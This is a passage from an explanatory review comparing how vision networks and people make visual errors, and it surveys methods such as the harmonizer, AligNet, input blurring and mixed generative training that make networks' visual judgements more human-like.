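Convolutional networks resembled people more than vision transformers did on mildly distorted pictures, although the transformers were usually more accurate on undistorted ones. On severely distorted pictures, the transformers resembled people more, and the κ of the convolutional networks fell almost to zero under heavy blur and noise. Models trained with both pictures and language, such as CLIP, did well on both mild and severe distortions. No network came close to the human ceiling.

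This is a useful warning against judging a network by one average over all distortions, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of architecture. The convolutional group contained older designs such as VGG and ResNet, while the researchers put EfficientNet, which is also convolutional, in the transformer group. Matching distortions by their difficulty for people also doesn't make them equally difficult for networks. If severe blur makes a network fail on nearly everything while people still recognise many pictures, its κ has to be low. The ceiling is uncertain too, because each distortion setting had only four participants.

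#### Are more accurate models less human?

In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested whether 45 models, including several large commercial ones, group visual elements as people do, for example by joining the parts of an outline into a whole object. They could calculate κ for only one of their four tasks. That task used 80 silhouettes from the experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, for which ten people's answers were available.

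The table gives some of the results for silhouettes. The first row shows the average accuracy of the ten people and the average κ between pairs of them.

| Observer | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.489 |
| ResNet-50 | 73.8% | 0.315 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 80.0% | 0.373 |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.453 |
| SigLIP | 83.8% | 0.365 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.0% | 0.452 |
| Idefics2-8B | 82.5% | 0.347 |
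| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5% | 0.319 |

SigLIP and CLIP were both trained to match pictures with text, but SigLIP was more accurate and had a lower κ. Similarly, among the freely available models that answer questions about pictures, all those more accurate than people had a lower κ than LLaVA-1.5-7B, which was slightly less accurate than people.

Across all 45 models, however, the paper's title is misleading, because more accurate models tended to have a slightly higher κ (rank correlation 0.38). Of the 34 models that were more accurate than people, 30 had a κ below the human ceiling. The other four, Claude Opus 4.6 and three versions of GPT-5, reached or exceeded it, so high accuracy didn't rule out human-like errors.

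Athreya and Malladi claim that κ can vary independently of accuracy, but the limits described by Klein and colleagues apply here. BEiT, a vision transformer, got only 36 per cent of the silhouettes right, so its κ with someone who got 71.9 per cent right could be at most about 0.36. Its low κ of 0.17 is therefore partly a result of its low accuracy. For SigLIP the limit is about 0.66, well above its score, which is better explained by errors that differ from people's.

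The exact order of the models is uncertain because there were only 80 silhouettes. κ values for pairs of people ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. The ResNet-50 result doesn't describe the network's ordinary classifications, because the researchers had used other silhouettes to build a new classifier on its internal representation.

The other three tasks were choosing the odd colour out of three, choosing the odd object out of three, and counting the colours in a chart. A model that resembled people on one task often didn't on another, and the rank correlations between tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.62. DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, was the best of the 15 models without text output at choosing the odd colour, but only average at choosing the odd object.

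## Training networks to see more as people do

Once engineers know that a network relies on different evidence than people do, they can try to change the network. Some methods alter the training pictures or add a penalty to the error formula. Others fine-tune a finished network on human judgements, and the one that takes the least work only blurs the input. Any of these methods may lead the network to use the evidence a person would use, or may only raise its score on a test of how closely it resembles people.

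### Repainting the training pictures

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, who made the cue-conflict pictures, also proposed a remedy for texture bias. They used a style-transfer program to replace the surface textures in each ImageNet photograph with the style of a randomly chosen painting. An elephant keeps its outline, but its skin takes on a texture unrelated to the label. A network trained on these pictures has to use the features that remain, mainly shape. This training raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22 to 81 per cent.

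The method needs no new human judgements because each picture keeps its label. It requires running the style-transfer program once per photograph, then a full training run. However, the cue-conflict test also uses style-transfer pictures, so the network was trained on the kind of picture it was tested on. Repainting also disrupts only cues in texture and colour. It would probably stop a network from linking tanks with grey skies, but a network could still recognise horses by the hurdles at a riding competition, because the outlines of the hurdles survive.

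### Penalising gradients in marked regions

If a search of the data has already identified the proxy feature, an engineer can target it directly. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add a penalty for using it. Someone first marks the irrelevant pixels in the training pictures. A(n, i) is 1 if pixel i of picture n is irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The network then trains on

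loss = −Σ log p(correct class) + λ₁ Σ [A(n, i) × ∂(Σ log p(k)) / ∂x(n, i)]² + λ₂ Σ weight²,

where the sum inside the derivative covers all classes k. The first term is the usual error and the last keeps the weights small. The middle term grows when a slight change to a marked pixel would change the network's probabilities. A marked pixel with a derivative of 0.4 adds λ₁ × 0.16 to the loss, and halving the derivative cuts this to a quarter. Unmarked pixels add nothing, so the network is free to use them.

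Engineers normally choose a setting like λ₁ by measuring accuracy on held-out pictures, but that doesn't work here because those pictures contain the same proxy. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal. Being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but at much higher values the network did no better than guessing.

The experimenters tested the method on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training pictures the shade of the square indicated the digit, while in the test pictures it was random. Without the penalty, the network got 99.6 per cent of the training pictures right but only 55 per cent of the test pictures. With the squares marked as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to 96 per cent, the same as on ordinary digits. This is direct evidence that the network stopped relying on the squares. But the network was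 small and fully connected, and the experimenters knew exactly where each square was.

Marking pictures by hand takes time, but not every picture needs to be marked. In an experiment with tiny artificial images, Ross and colleagues had to mark about 1,000, or 5 per cent of the training set, to make the network switch from one rule to another. Fifty marked images were enough when every training batch included some of them.

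They also suggest a procedure for when nobody knows what the proxy is. The program trains one network, marks the pixels where its gradients are largest, and trains a second network with a penalty on those pixels. On the digits, the second network reached normal accuracy although nobody had marked the squares. Some later networks in the series went back to using the squares, so a person still has to compare the networks and choose one.

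The penalty is zero wherever the score is already saturated, so it misses the same things as the gradient map. It also can't target a photograph's overall brightness, because marking every pixel would penalise the network for using the tank too.

### Matching the parts that people find informative

People can also mark what a network should use, rather than what it should ignore. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) used data from an online game called ClickMe. A player reveals the parts of a photograph that seem most useful for recognising the object, and a partner, here VGG16, tries to name it. The game produced importance maps for 196,499 ImageNet pictures.

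The researchers first compared these maps with the gradient maps of 84 networks. They calculated a rank correlation for each picture and divided the average by 0.66, the correlation between the maps of two halves of the players. DenseNet121 had the highest agreement, 38 per cent, from a correlation of 0.25. Agreement tended to fall among more accurate networks. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8 per cent, had 22 per cent agreement, the same as a version of BagNet that was 63 per cent accurate. Half the networks did no better than a single map made by averaging all the human ones, which was brightest near the centre. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) restates the trade-off between accuracy and agreement.

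Gradient maps are noisy, so the trade-off might only have meant that the more accurate networks had noisier maps. Fel and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on maps shrunk by factors of 4 and 16, and the trade-off remained. ClickMe players may have learned to reveal what VGG16 could recognise, but the trade-off also appeared with 200 pictures from an earlier version of the game in which both players were people.

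#### The harmonizer

Their remedy, the neural harmonizer, adds a term to the training loss that measures the distance between the network's gradient map and the human map:

1. Shrink both maps to several sizes, because clicks are too imprecise to compare pixel by pixel.
2. Rescale each map to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. Set negative values to zero, so that only the most important areas count.
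4. Measure the distance between the maps at each size and add up the results.

Suppose a human map has the four values 4, 2, 1 and 1. After steps 2 and 3 they become 1.63, 0, 0 and 0. A network map of 8, 4, 2 and 2 gives the same result, so the distance is zero even though its gradients are twice as large. A network map of 1, 1, 2 and 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1.63, so the distance is 2.31.

The researchers trained four networks in this way, three of them convolutional. They used only the ordinary classification loss for pictures without a human map. Training took about a day on eight Google TPU cores, so most of the work lies in collecting the clicks. A vision transformer gained the most, with its agreement with people rising from 28.7 to 72.6 per cent and its accuracy improving by 4 per cent. VGG16 and ResNet50 made similar gains. EfficientNetB0 agreed with people much more than before but was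 hardly more accurate.

Since training rewarded the harmonized networks for having human-like gradient maps, a better map score proves little by itself. A separate experiment is more convincing. It gave 199 people about half a second to decide whether a picture showed an animal, with between 1 and 100 per cent of its most informative parts visible. As more of these parts were shown, the harmonized networks' accuracy rose in a more human-like way than that of ordinary networks, although their training didn't require this.

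Harmonizing hardly changed, however, how well the transformer's attention weights, another kind of heatmap, correlated with the human maps. The correlation was 0.393 before harmonizing and 0.38 after. Fel and colleagues suggest that harmonizing changed how the network combines information into a decision rather than where it directs attention. The result is also a reason not to judge the change by gradient maps alone. Planting a proxy, like the grey squares, would test more directly whether a harmonized network stops using evidence that people would reject.

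### AligNet: copying how people group objects

Clicks show where people find evidence in a picture, but not how they think different objects are related. One vision transformer represented lizards as similar to plants and fruit because of shared textures, colours and backgrounds. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) developed a method called AligNet to correct such groupings. Their paper, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, appeared in *Nature* in November 2025.

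The human judgements come from THINGS, a collection in which 12,340 people made 4.7 million odd-one-out choices among pictures of 1,854 objects. For each choice, a person saw three pictures and picked the one least like the other two. Someone who picks the car from a dog, a cat and a car has judged the dog and the cat to be the most similar pair.

**A teacher.** The researchers took SigLIP, a large network trained to match pictures with text, and kept its weights fixed. They fitted a linear transformation to its representation *x* of each picture:

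*x*′ = W*x* + b.

The similarity S of two pictures is the sum of the products of their transformed representations, number by number. The probability that *i* and *j* are the most similar pair among *i*, *j* and *k* is

exp(S(i, j)) / [exp(S(i, j)) + exp(S(i, k)) + exp(S(j, k))].

If the dog and cat have a similarity of 3 and the other two pairs each have a similarity of 1, the car is the odd one out with a probability of 79 per cent. Fitting adjusts W and b until these probabilities match estimates of how divided people would be over each triplet. A penalty stops W from distorting the original representation too much. The teacher's agreement with human choices rose from 44.2 to 61.7 per cent. Guessing gives 33.3 per cent, and the estimated limit is 66.7 per cent.

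**Synthetic triplets.** The teacher can now label pictures that no person has judged. The researchers sorted the ImageNet photographs into clusters according to the teacher's representations, then made 10 million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. They recorded the teacher's three probabilities for each triplet.

**Students.** Finally, they fine-tuned other pretrained networks to reproduce those probabilities. For one triplet the loss is

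Σ teacher probability × log(teacher probability / student probability), summed over the three pairs.

If the teacher gives 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and the student gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the loss is 0.33. The loss falls to zero when the two sets of values match. A second term keeps the student's weights close to their original values. According to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* (2025), this fine-tuning takes several orders of magnitude less computation than training from scratch. The large human data set already existed, but an engineer working with X-rays would need new human judgements.

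#### What the human data added

To test the students, the researchers collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people. On coarse triplets, which show three different kinds of thing, the students' agreement with the majority choice rose from 35–57 per cent to 66–69 per cent, though the main text gives the lowest starting value as 36 per cent. The table includes a control in which the students copied the original SigLIP, before its adjustment to human judgements.

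| Student | Before | After copying the original SigLIP | After AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained with labels | 36.1% | 56.2% | 67.7% |
| ViT-L, trained with labels | 35.5% | 57.8% | 68.6% |
| SigLIP, smaller version | 46.9% | 51.7% | 68.5% |
| DINOv2 | 57.4% | 49.4% | 68.6% |

For ViT-B, about 20 points of the 32-point gain came from copying a better network, and the rest required human judgements. For DINOv2, copying the original SigLIP made agreement worse, so the whole gain depended on the human data.

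The gains were smaller on triplets from within one category. The students reached 59 to 63 per cent, and DINOv1, which started at 62.9 per cent, didn't improve.

#### How a model can agree with people more than they agree with each other

Agreement between people on the coarse triplets was only 62 per cent, lower than any AligNet student's score, but the two figures measure different things. Five people judged each triplet. The human figure is how often one person's choice matched the majority of the other four, while a student's score is how often its choice matched the majority of all five.

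Suppose only two answers are plausible, and each of five people independently has a 70 per cent chance of choosing the more popular one. A person then agrees with the majority of the other four 61 per cent of the time, if we break ties at random. A model that always gives the popular answer agrees with the majority of all five 84 per cent of the time. The model scores higher because it lacks the individual variation that makes people disagree, not because it is more human than they are. Models can therefore score above 62 per cent, and a score of 69 per cent doesn't mean that they have completely matched human judgement.

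#### Did the representation improve?

Some of the other evidence that AligNet may have improved the networks comes from outside the training task. On coarse triplets, the students' uncertainty now correlated with people's response times at about 0.5, up from less than 0.2. In 32 of 40 comparisons, the students also classified new pictures better after seeing only one example of each class. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

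But similarity judgements don't specify which pixels to use, so a network could group lizards with other animals and still recognise them partly by the leaves behind them. It is also uncertain how well the method works on convolutional networks, because all the students were vision transformers. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite earlier work in which architecture had little effect on agreement with human similarity judgements, and the ordinary convolutional networks they tested had similar weaknesses, with ResNet-50 scoring 46.5 per cent on coarse triplets. Success is therefore plausible, but confirming it would require fine-tuning a convolutional student.

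### Blurring the picture

A much simpler method leaves the network's weights unchanged. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) started from Imagen, a picture-generating model that made unusually human-like errors when used as a classifier. Other researchers had attributed these errors to its generative training. But Imagen also shrinks its input to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes fine detail, so Wolff and colleagues tried removing fine detail from the input of an ordinary classifier. They used a large vision transformer from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and tested it on the distorted pictures from the 2021 comparison of people and networks. The table gives error consistency (κ) with people, shape bias and accuracy.

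| Observer | κ with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 0.60 | 78% |
| OpenCLIP, input shrunk to 64 × 64 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, input blurred | 0.37 | 0.96 | 72% |

Blurring the input closed more than half of the gap in κ between OpenCLIP and people, with almost no extra computation. Nearly all the other models tested also improved, including convolutional ones. A ResNet-101 with blurred input reached a shape bias of 0.8 without further training.

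Part of the rise in κ probably comes from the change in accuracy alone, because blurring lowered the model's accuracy to exactly that of people, which raises the highest possible κ. If we treat the average accuracies as those of one person and one model, this limit is 0.84 before blurring and 1 after it. If κ stayed at the same fraction of its limit, it would rise from 0.28 to 0.33, which is over half of the improvement. This is a rough estimate, since the benchmark averages κ over many distortions. Wolff and colleagues acknowledge that κ is connected to accuracy, and calculate that the highest κ any model could reach on the benchmark is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67 per cent.

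The increase in shape bias isn't surprising either, because blurring removes texture and leaves large shapes. If the network receives a sharp picture again, it will respond to texture as before.

A better argument that the gain is real is that people saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, and human vision loses much fine detail at such short exposures. When Wolff and colleagues replaced the blur with a filter based on earlier measurements of human sensitivity to detail, which nobody had fitted to the benchmark, κ was still 0.365. The blur therefore seems to give the network roughly the information that people had, which makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't make the network process that information as people do.

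Blurring helps against proxy features only when they lie in fine detail. It would weaken many compression traces, but it leaves a photograph's average brightness almost unchanged, so the weather detector would still work.

### Between generative and discriminative training

Imagen's generative training might still have helped, but Imagen differs from ordinary classifiers in too many ways to tell. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) therefore varied only the training goal of a convolutional network, a Wide ResNet, in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*. Discriminative training teaches a network which label fits a picture, while generative training teaches it which pictures are likely to occur.

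One network can learn both because the softmax ignores the overall level of the class scores. Raising the scores of 6, 4 and 3 in the earlier example to 8, 6 and 5 leaves the probabilities unchanged but makes the sum of the exponentials 7.4 times as large. The researchers used this sum to represent how likely the picture is:

p(picture) = Σ exp(score of k) / Z, summed over all classes k,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities of all possible pictures add up to 1. Nobody can compute Z exactly, so the program generates sample pictures from the network and trains it to rate real pictures as more likely than these. The network maximises

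α × generative term + (1 − α) × discriminative term,

after rescaling the generative term so that both have a similar influence on the weights. They trained 11 versions, from α = 0 (purely discriminative) to α = 1 (purely generative).

An intermediate version came closest to people on each of the six comparisons. The best α was 0.3 for matching the ClickMe maps, 0.5 for judging how glossy a surface looks, and 0.8 for reproducing people's uncertainty about ambiguous pictures. Most of the others were between 0.5 and 0.6. Shape bias rose steadily with α and reached nearly 0.7 in the best mixed networks, well below the human 0.96.

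The purely generative network never came first, but this is weak evidence for balancing generative and classification training, because that network had not learned to classify. The researchers left it out of one analysis of shape bias for that reason. The more useful finding is that adding some generative training to a classifier made it more human-like when the architecture stayed the same. Blurring can't explain this difference, since the networks being compared had the same input resolution. But their error consistency remained below Imagen's, and no single α was best for everything, so an engineer would have to decide which kind of resemblance to people matters.

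The method also takes a lot of computation, because generating sample pictures requires many extra passes through the network during training. To make it feasible on ImageNet, the researchers had to use compressed versions of the photographs.

### Should a network see as people do?

The main argument against training networks to see more as people do is that the most useful cue may be one that people don't see. Fel and colleagues mention biomedical networks that have outperformed people at tasks such as detecting dead cells, which have a definite biological answer. If such a network relies on a faint pattern that no expert marks, training it to match experts' clicks would make it rely less on its best evidence. Wolff and colleagues argue more generally that a machine more accurate than people must use features that people don't. This is likely when the difference in accuracy is large, but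 a network could also do better by using the same features without lapses of attention.

People also make mistakes, and Chang Ortega and colleagues warn that a human-like network may reproduce human errors and biases. Muttenthaler and colleagues accept that perfect agreement with people may not be desirable. The drop in accuracy from 78 to 72 per cent with blurring is welcome in a model of human vision, which is meant to fail where people do, but not for someone who needs correct labels.

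Higher accuracy on a benchmark doesn't prove that a network has found a better cue. ImageNet's labels contain errors, and Fel and colleagues consider it equally likely that recent networks improved partly by exploiting shortcuts in the dataset. The pneumonia networks, for example, gained an advantage by recognising the hospital, but lost it on patients from elsewhere. Making networks more human-like doesn't have to reduce their accuracy, either. The harmonized networks classified ImageNet photographs at least as well as before, and AligNet usually improved performance on new tasks.

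The reply is strongest for everyday photographs, because people decide what counts as a cat or a chair. It is weaker for a disease that a biopsy or the patient's later health can confirm. An engineer can test an unfamiliar cue for such a disease on patients from new hospitals and keep it if it still predicts the diagnosis. A gradient penalty can remove a cue that fails this test, such as a printed hospital tag, without making the network ignore every other cue that doctors overlook. But if the network keeps a cue that people can't see, a doctor can't check an individual diagnosis by looking at the same evidence and has to rely on how often the network has been right about similar patients.
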